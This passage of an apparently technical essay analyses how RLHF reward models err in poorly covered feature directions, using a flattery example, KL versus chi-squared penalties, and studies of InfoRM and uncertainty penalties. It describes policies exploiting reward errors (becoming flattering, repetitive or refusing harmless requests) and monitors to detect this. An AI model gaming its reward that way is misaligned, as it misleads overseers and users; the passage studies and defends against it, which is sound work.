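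The guarantee becomes less useful as η grows. In the table, the cap e^η and the target's actual density ratio are almost equal at η = 1, but at η = 10 the cap is more than 200 times larger. If rewards range over R units instead of one, the cap is e^(ηR). With a penalty coefficient 1/η of 0.1 and rewards that range over five units, the cap is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for the guarantee to have practical value. A greedy learner may still do well in that case, but this argument gives no reason to expect it.

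The cap also requires a bounded reward estimate. Direct preference optimisation starts from the same regularised objective but fits the policy directly to the labels. The labels constrain only the relative probabilities of compared responses, so a policy that moves most of its probability to responses nobody compared can fit them equally well. The method can therefore fail even if the data cover the best policy.

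All of these results assume that the reference policy generated the data. If another model generated the compared responses, a policy can stay close to the reference and still be far from the data. The density ratio between the reference and the data then multiplies the cap.

### Penalties that remove the dependence on coverage

Some penalties restrict the policy more strongly than the KL divergence. An f-divergence averages f(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's responses, for some convex function f. The KL divergence uses f(x) = x log x, whose second derivative, 1/x, approaches zero as x grows. As the policy puts more probability on a response that is rare under the reference policy, the marginal penalty therefore rises more and more slowly. Zhao and colleagues also study strongly convex functions, whose second derivative never falls below some α > 0. For example, (x − 1)²/2 gives the chi-squared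 divergence and has α = 1.

For these penalties, a greedy learner provably needs on the order of η·log N/(α·ε) samples, with no coverage coefficient. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate in general, and both results extend to comparisons. In the proof, changing the estimated reward of a response changes its probability by at most η/α times the change in reward times the response's probability under π_ref. Errors on rare responses therefore have little effect on the policy, and the loss is at most η/α times the mean squared error under π_ref, which the data keep small.

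Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between the two penalties in simulations. For a problem with linear rewards, they collected data with three policies that differed in coverage. Under the KL penalty, the loss differed consistently between the datasets at the same sample size. Under the chi-squared penalty, the losses nearly coincided once the samples were large enough. When the features came from images of handwritten digits, the gap in loss between datasets was considerable at first under the KL penalty but closed as the sample grew. It closed sooner under the chi-squared penalty.

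The coverage coefficient disappears from the bound partly because the chi-squared penalty keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference. Under this penalty, the optimal policy gives a response at most 1 + η times as often as the reference does, compared with e^η times under the KL penalty. In the example where the reference gives the best response 1 per cent of the time, the optimal policy gives it about 6 per cent of the time at η = 5 and 11 per cent at η = 10. Under the KL penalty, the figures were 60 and 99.6 per cent. To give the best response 90 per cent of the time under the chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy would need an η of about 90. The number of samples in the bound is proportional to η, so the same regularised loss would take 18 times as many samples as at η = 5. The rarity of the best response therefore still affects the number of samples needed to reach a high reward,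 because a rarer response requires a larger η.

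## What poorly covered directions mean for a trained reward model

The confidence ellipsoid that bounds a policy's lost reward also bounds a reward model's error on any single response. An engineer can use this bound to tell which of the model's scores depend on many labels and which depend on a few labels or on the model's initial weights.

### An error limit for each response

Let z be the features of a response minus those of a baseline response to the same prompt. When θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

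|θ̂·z − θ*·z| ≤ f·‖z‖_M⁻¹.

The left side is the error in the response's estimated gain over the baseline. With probability 1 − δ, the bound holds for all responses at once, including those a policy finds by searching for high scores. For a response chosen before anyone sees the labels, the standard error √(zᵀH⁻¹z/n), where H is the Fisher information matrix, gives a tighter estimate of the error's size.

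A hypothetical reward model has two features, accuracy and flattery, and is trained on 10,000 comparisons. In 9,980 of the pairs, the two responses differ by one unit of accuracy and are equally flattering. In the other 20, they are equally accurate and differ by one unit of flattery. Σ_D is then diagonal, with entries 0.998 and 0.002. Labellers mildly dislike flattery, so the true weights are 1 for accuracy and −0.25 for flattery.

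In a pair that tests flattery, a labeller prefers the more flattering response with probability 0.44. In about 22 per cent of datasets with only 20 such labels, more than half the labels favour flattery. If 12 of the 20 do, the maximum-likelihood weight for flattery is log(12/8), or 0.41, which has the wrong sign. The table assumes the accuracy weight is exactly right and sets λ = 0.

| Change from the baseline | Norm of z | Estimated gain | Standard error | True gain |
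|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit more accurate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit more flattering | 22.4 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 5 units more flattering | 112 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −1.25 |

The model gives its highest score to the worst of the three responses. The norm shows that this score is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

### What determines the weight of a rarely tested feature

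In the example, 20 noisy labels determine the flattery weight. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss, which has the most effect where labels are few. Adding a penalty of 0.0005·|θ|² to the average loss lowers the accuracy weight from 1 to 0.995 and the flattery weight from 0.41 to 0.13. A policy trained on this reward would still gain from flattery, but less for the same amount of it.

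Stopping training early has a similar effect. Plain gradient descent fits each direction at a speed proportional to the curvature of the loss along it, and here the curvature is about 400 times as large for accuracy as for flattery. By the time the accuracy weight has moved 99 per cent of the way to its final value, the flattery weight has moved only about 1 per cent. Adam, an optimiser commonly used for neural networks, rescales the step for each parameter and can fit a rare feature much sooner.

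If no pair differed in flattery, the gradient of the loss would have no component along that feature. The flattery weight would stay at its starting value, or shrink to zero if there were a penalty on large weights. A weight of zero is equivalent to assuming that labellers are indifferent to flattery. If they dislike it, a policy that becomes more flattering as a side effect of some other change loses true reward, but its score doesn't fall to reflect this.

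### Why held-out comparisons miss the error

Engineers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons. These normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so features that rarely differ within the training pairs rarely differ within the held-out pairs either. In the example, a held-out set of 1,000 comparisons contains about two pairs that differ in flattery. On average, the model with the wrong flattery weight agrees with labellers 73.05 per cent of the time, and a model with the true weights agrees 73.07 per cent of the time. The standard error of a measured accuracy is 1.4 percentage points at this sample size. To tell from labellers' choices that they dislike flattery, an engineer would need roughly 250 pairs that differ in it, which would require about 125,000 held-out comparisons.

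Experiments on language models have found the same kind of mismatch between held-out accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced InfoRM, a reward model that compresses the features before computing a reward, and compared it with a standard reward model. Both were trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The researchers then trained a policy on each, without a penalty for departing from the starting model, and GPT-4 judged the policies' responses. The table gives results for the helpfulness data, with ties left out of the last column.

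| Base model | Held-out accuracy, standard | Held-out accuracy, InfoRM | InfoRM policy's wins and losses against the standard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.6% | 73.7% | 58.5% to 13.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 73.4% | 73.6% | 40.5% to 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 73.6% | 75.5% to 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 74.4% | 71.1% to 13.4% |

The held-out accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points, and the standard model's is higher in two cases, yet the InfoRM policy wins clearly every time. InfoRM does lead by 1.2 to 3.8 points on Reward Bench, whose pairs come from other sources. Miao and colleagues didn't measure the coverage of the comparisons, so poor coverage is only one possible reason why reward models with similar accuracy produced such different policies. The results show that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how a policy trained on the reward will perform.

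### Measuring the norm on last-layer features

Zhang and colleagues computed an inverse-covariance norm from the last hidden layer of a reward model. They argue that pre-training on large amounts of text makes this layer's features useful for many tasks, whereas the final weights depend entirely on the comparisons and are therefore the main source of uncertainty. As evidence, they cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer made a network rely much less on spurious correlations.

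Their theorem bounds the error in a response's reward by

b·√(eᵀM_D⁻¹e) + constant,

where e is the response's last-layer feature vector, M_D is the sum of eeᵀ over the single responses in the data plus a multiple of the identity, and b corresponds to the confidence radius. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. The constant is the same for every response, so Zhang and colleagues drop it when they rank responses by uncertainty. As a bound on the error itself, however, the first term is not enough without it. The theorem also concerns the absolute reward of one response, which comparisons cannot determine, so it can hold only if some other assumption fixes the zero of the reward scale.

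The norm takes little computation. Once an engineer has inverted M_D, each response takes about d² multiplications, or 17 million for 4,096 features. A network with seven billion parameters uses far more than that to process a single word.

To test whether the norm detects real errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced human labellers with a larger "gold" reward model built on the language model Llama-13B. They used its labels to train a smaller reward model built on Llama-7B. They then trained a policy on the smaller model's reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for this step, and recorded responses every ten steps. They ran the experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. On both, the smaller model's reward kept rising while the gold reward eventually fell, and the norm rose as the gap between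 the two rewards grew.

They also tried a common alternative, the variance among the rewards of three separately trained models with three billion parameters each. On TL;DR this variance did not rise steadily with the gap between the rewards, and using five models instead of three did not help. Any measure of distance from the starting policy tends to grow during training, so a rising norm would be weak evidence by itself. The comparison strengthens that evidence because the variance among the small models could also have risen during training, yet it tracked the gap less well than the norm did.

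A second experiment trained the reward model on human comparisons, and GPT-4 and human labellers together judged the resulting policies' responses. The tested method penalises the norm of the difference between the policy's average features and those of a set of reference responses. The table shows its wins and losses against five alternatives.

| Alternative | Helpfulness and harmlessness | TL;DR |
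|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| Same norm, applied to each response | 36.0% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Variance of three small models, applied to each response | 43.0% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| Penalty without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

The second row best isolates the penalty's effect, because both methods use reference responses. On TL;DR, the margin in that row is 16 points, compared with 57 against plain PPO, so much of the apparent advantage over PPO may have little to do with uncertainty. Subtracting the reference responses' reward does not change which policy is best under PPO's objective, so the smaller margin probably reflects a change in how training proceeds.

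The last row tests the choice of the reference vector v by removing the reference responses, which sets v to zero. The version with references wins by 57 points on TL;DR but by only 6 on the other dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the references, which was high for TL;DR and uneven in the other data. This agrees with the theory, in which a poor reference weakens the guarantee. They did not test larger models, and they suggest that earlier layers might give better estimates of uncertainty than the last one.

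### A distance from the starting model's responses

The penalty that Miao and colleagues propose is a distance in a smaller feature space. InfoRM passes the network's output through an information bottleneck, a layer of 128 or 256 numbers trained to predict the labels while retaining as little other information about the text as possible. A small network then turns these numbers into a reward. If h is the bottleneck's output for a response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the outputs for the starting model's responses, the penalty is proportional to

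√((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)).

The starting model here has been trained on example conversations but not yet on a reward. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward model, which they defined as responses that were very repetitive, refused harmless requests or went off topic. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses lay much farther from μ than other responses. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups, which suggests that the exploiting responses differed from normal ones in directions where normal responses vary little.

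The next table shows the wins and losses of InfoRM with this penalty against InfoRM without a penalty and against InfoRM with the usual KL penalty.

| Base model | No penalty, helpful | No penalty, harmless | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2% to 24.2% | 39.2% to 16.3% | 57.0% to 13.0% | 30.0% to 24.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8% to 20.8% | 43.6% to 17.9% | 62.4% to 16.8% | 32.0% to 26.0% |
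| Mistral-7B | 31.5% to 19.4% | 42.0% to 20.3% | 50.7% to 15.9% | 33.3% to 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% to 28.1% | 34.8% to 19.6% | 51.2% to 17.0% | 31.6% to 27.5% |

Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM helps little on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone already prevented visible exploitation, and more on harmlessness prompts, where some exploitation remained. The distance penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is larger on helpfulness prompts. The KL penalty restricts the probability of every word, which Miao and colleagues think prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones. On harmlessness prompts, where exploitation was the main problem, the KL penalty did nearly as well as the distance penalty.

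#### The link to pessimism

Miao and colleagues also derive their penalty from the pessimistic objective of Zhu and colleagues and call the two equivalent. They start with the covariance of the feature differences between compared responses, but replace it with twice the covariance of the features of single responses from the starting model. To justify this step, they assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the starting model and that the features average to zero. The products of one response's features with the other's then vanish on average.

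But two responses to the same prompt share whatever depends on the prompt, so they are not independent across the dataset. The products vanish only if the features average to zero for each prompt separately. Suppose a formality feature has a standard deviation of 1 between prompts but only 0.1 between responses to the same prompt. Twice the covariance of single responses is then 2.02, while the mean squared difference within a pair is 0.02. A response one unit more formal than the baseline has a norm of 0.7 under the approximation and 7.1 under the comparison covariance. The approximation makes formality look well covered because formal prompts are common, even though labellers almost never chose between a formal and an informal answer.

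Other steps in the derivation also fail to establish an equivalence. It swaps the order of a minimum and an average, which turns the joint penalty into a per-response one. It also assumes a linear reward, although InfoRM computes the reward with a small nonlinear network. The reference vector appears only at the end, as the average features of the starting model's responses, and the earlier assumption would make that average zero. The penalty resembles pessimism and works well in the experiments, but the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

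#### Outliers in a standard reward model

Miao and colleagues found that distance from the starting model's responses in a standard reward model's feature space was not a reliable sign that a response exploited the reward. They conclude that their penalty works only with the information bottleneck.

This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose norm used a standard reward model and rose along with its errors, but the two groups ran different tests. Zhang's group tracked averages during training, while Miao's group checked whether individual outliers were bad responses. Miao's group also used a two-dimensional plot of the features, which does not preserve inverse-covariance distances. The average norm can rise steadily even when the norm is a poor classifier of single responses.

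The theory also gives reasons to expect imperfect classification. A large norm means the comparisons leave a score uncertain, but the score may still be correct. Conversely, a policy can exploit a reward error unrelated to coverage. If labellers favour long answers regardless of content, the comparisons may test length thoroughly, and the model will correctly learn a preference that its developers don't want. Long answers will then have high scores and small norms.

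To monitor training, Miao and colleagues count the responses whose squared distance from μ is implausibly large for the starting model, using a chi-squared test at the 1 per cent level. On Llama2-7B, stopping the training of a standard policy when this count rose gave better results than the KL penalty did. But the test can miss a moderate change in one direction. With 128 features, the squared distance of an ordinary response averages 128, and the test flags a response only above about 168. If every response became three standard deviations more flattering, the average would rise only to 137.

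Averaging the features before taking the distance would reveal this change. Over 1,000 responses, the random variation nearly cancels and adds about 0.13 to the squared distance, while the shift in flattery adds 9. The average would therefore lie about 3.0 from μ, compared with about 0.4 for an unchanged policy.

### When the features come from the same labels

The confidence radius of Zhu and colleagues assumes a fixed feature map, but training a reward model usually adjusts its features and weights together, using the same comparisons. In an extreme case, the labels on 1,000 pairs are coin flips, and a large network memorises them by learning a feature that equals 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one. Every pair differs by one unit along this feature, so Σ_D has an entry of 1 for it and coverage looks ideal. The feature also gets a large weight because it fits the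 labels perfectly, but it doesn't help predict new labels.

The proof fails here because it relies on the label noise averaging out across the feature differences, which doesn't happen if the features have already been fit to that noise. One remedy is to split the comparisons, using one part to train the features and the other to fit the final weights and compute Σ_D, but each step then has fewer labels.

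Training can also hide a gap in coverage. If flattery hardly helps predict the labels, a network may learn nearly the same features for flattering and plain versions of an answer. The difference between them then has a small norm because the features no longer represent flattery. An information bottleneck encourages this because its training objective favours discarding information that does not help predict preferences. The reward would then give the policy little incentive to flatter, but neither the reward nor the distance penalty would respond if the policy became more flattering for some other reason.

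Engineers must compute Σ_D from the finished network's features, because the features change throughout training. If they later retrain the reward model on new labels, they have to recompute the matrix, and a norm of 10 may not mean the same in the new model as in the old one. Norms stay comparable only if the new features are an invertible linear transformation of the old ones and λ is negligible.

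### When the reward is not linear in the features

Suppose labellers like longer responses up to a point, so a response of length t has reward t − t²/4. The reward peaks at t = 2 and returns to zero at t = 4. The compared responses have lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model is linear in length. It learns a slope of about 0.75, which fits these responses well.

The model predicts a gain of 3.0 for an answer of length 4 over an answer of length 0, but the true gain is zero. The norm of the difference is 9.8, and with 100,000 comparisons the standard error is only about 0.06. More comparisons of short answers would reduce the standard error but not the error of 3.0.

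The norm nevertheless remains relevant when the linear model is slightly wrong. Suppose that some linear reward is within ε of the true one for every response. For a least-squares fit to reward gaps, the resulting error in a response's gain over the baseline is at most

2ε·(1 + ‖z‖_Σ_D⁻¹),

in addition to the error from noisy labels. The first part comes from the response and its baseline, and the second part arises because the compared pairs pull the weights slightly away from the best linear approximation. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.2 for a response with a norm of 1. For a norm of 64, which is typical for an ordinary pair when there are 4,096 features, the limit is 6.5, too large to be useful. The same small misfit can therefore be harmless in well-covered directions and serious elsewhere, whatever the number of labels.

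Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also assume a linear reward. They warn that people could underestimate alignment errors if they apply such guarantees in safety-critical settings without accounting for the possibility that the model is wrong.

### The part of a response outside the data

In a large network, some feature directions may not vary in any compared pair. We can then split a response's difference from the baseline into two perpendicular parts, z = z_c + z_r. The covered part z_c is a weighted sum of the compared feature differences, and the residual z_r is perpendicular to all of them. When θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the error in the response's estimated gain is at most

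f·‖z_c‖_M⁻¹ + 2B·|z_r|.

More labels on the same kind of comparisons shrink the first term but not the second, which is constrained only by the length limit B. With B = 1 and a residual of length 0.3, the second term is 0.6.

Li and colleagues use a similar split to study how well a policy performs on prompts that were absent from its training. If the features of the training prompts do not span the whole space, the true weights cannot be identified exactly, so they aim for a policy with a small loss instead. Their main assumption is that every feature vector consists of a part within the span of the training data and a residual whose length shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training prompts. Under this assumption, the loss shrinks like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not grow with the number of features, but it does depend on how unevenly the data cover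 the directions within their span.

The result does not directly apply to a reward model trained on comparisons, because Li and colleagues assume that the learner can observe the true reward of any response to a training prompt. A single prompt then covers every direction in which its possible responses differ, whereas in a comparison dataset it covers only the difference between the two responses the labeller saw. If the models that wrote the responses never vary in flattery, the residual along flattery stays the same size as the dataset grows, and the assumption fails.

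Even for prompts alone, the assumption is demanding because it must hold for every prompt and every training set. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a subject with its own feature. A training set of 1,000 prompts misses that subject 90 per cent of the time, and the residual for a prompt on it is then the full length of the feature. This barely changes the average residual over prompts, but the assumption limits the largest one. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features, but these satisfied the assumption by design, so they do not show whether it holds for language models.

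### Choosing new comparisons

The direct remedy for a poorly covered direction is to collect comparisons that vary along it. Under the rule from Zhu and colleagues mentioned earlier, an engineer picks the pair whose feature difference x has the largest norm. To see how much one new comparison helps, let A = n(Σ_D + λI), so that zᵀA⁻¹z is the squared norm of z divided by n. Adding a comparison with difference x, while keeping nλ fixed, lowers this quantity by

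(zᵀA⁻¹x)² / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

In the flattery example, adding 380 pairs that differ by one unit of flattery would raise the number of relevant labels from 20 to 400. The standard error of the flattery weight would fall from 0.46 to 0.10, which is enough to show in most cases that labellers dislike flattery. Reaching the same precision with comparisons in the old proportions would take 190,000 more labels. Since the existing models rarely produce such pairs, an engineer might have to ask a model to rewrite an answer in a more flattering tone without changing its content.

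Picking the pair with the largest norm also moves the data towards the optimal design, whose worst-case norm is √d, because that pair increases the determinant of A the most. The matrix depends only on features, so an engineer can update it after each choice and plan a whole batch before any labelling starts.

Updating the ranking after each pick can prevent all the new comparisons from testing the same feature. Suppose the data also contain five comparisons in which the responses differ by one unit in a third feature, the use of emoji. If an engineer ranks the candidate pairs once and takes the top 200, all of them may test emoji. If the engineer updates the ranking after each pick, the first 15 pairs test emoji, and the remaining 185 divide almost evenly between emoji and flattery.

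This rule covers every direction, even those no plausible policy would move along. If the candidate policy uses no more emoji than the baseline, more than half of the 200 labels don't lower its κ. An engineer with a particular policy in mind can instead choose the pair that most reduces zᵀA⁻¹z, where z is that policy's average difference from the baseline. In this case, all 200 labels would go to flattery.

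An even simpler method is to compare the policy's own responses with the baseline's responses to the same prompts. If these comparisons make up a share α of the enlarged dataset, κ for that policy is at most 1/√α, apart from sampling error in its average features. This is because, as shown earlier, the average difference between the two sides of a set of pairs has a norm of at most 1 in the covariance of those pairs. For example, a policy five units more flattering than the baseline has κ = 112 in the original data. Adding 1,000 such comparisons makes α equal to 1/11 and reduces κ to 3.3. Labellers would prefer the baseline in about 78 per cent of these pairs, so the first 50 labels would usually be enough to reveal the problem. A policy retrained on the corrected reward may then move in another direction, and the engineer would have to repeat the process.

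The error bound of Zhu and colleagues holds if the choice of comparison pairs depends only on features, but the proof doesn't apply if the choice depends on earlier labels, as it does when new responses come from a policy trained on those labels. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound can be combined with existing results on exploration for linear rewards to give guarantees for learners that collect data as they go.

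An unrestricted search for the largest norm can also produce useless pairs. Feature vectors far from all the data may belong to garbled text, and the choice between garbled text and a normal answer is so predictable that it provides little information about the weights. Restricting the search to fluent responses of similar quality avoids most of these pairs.
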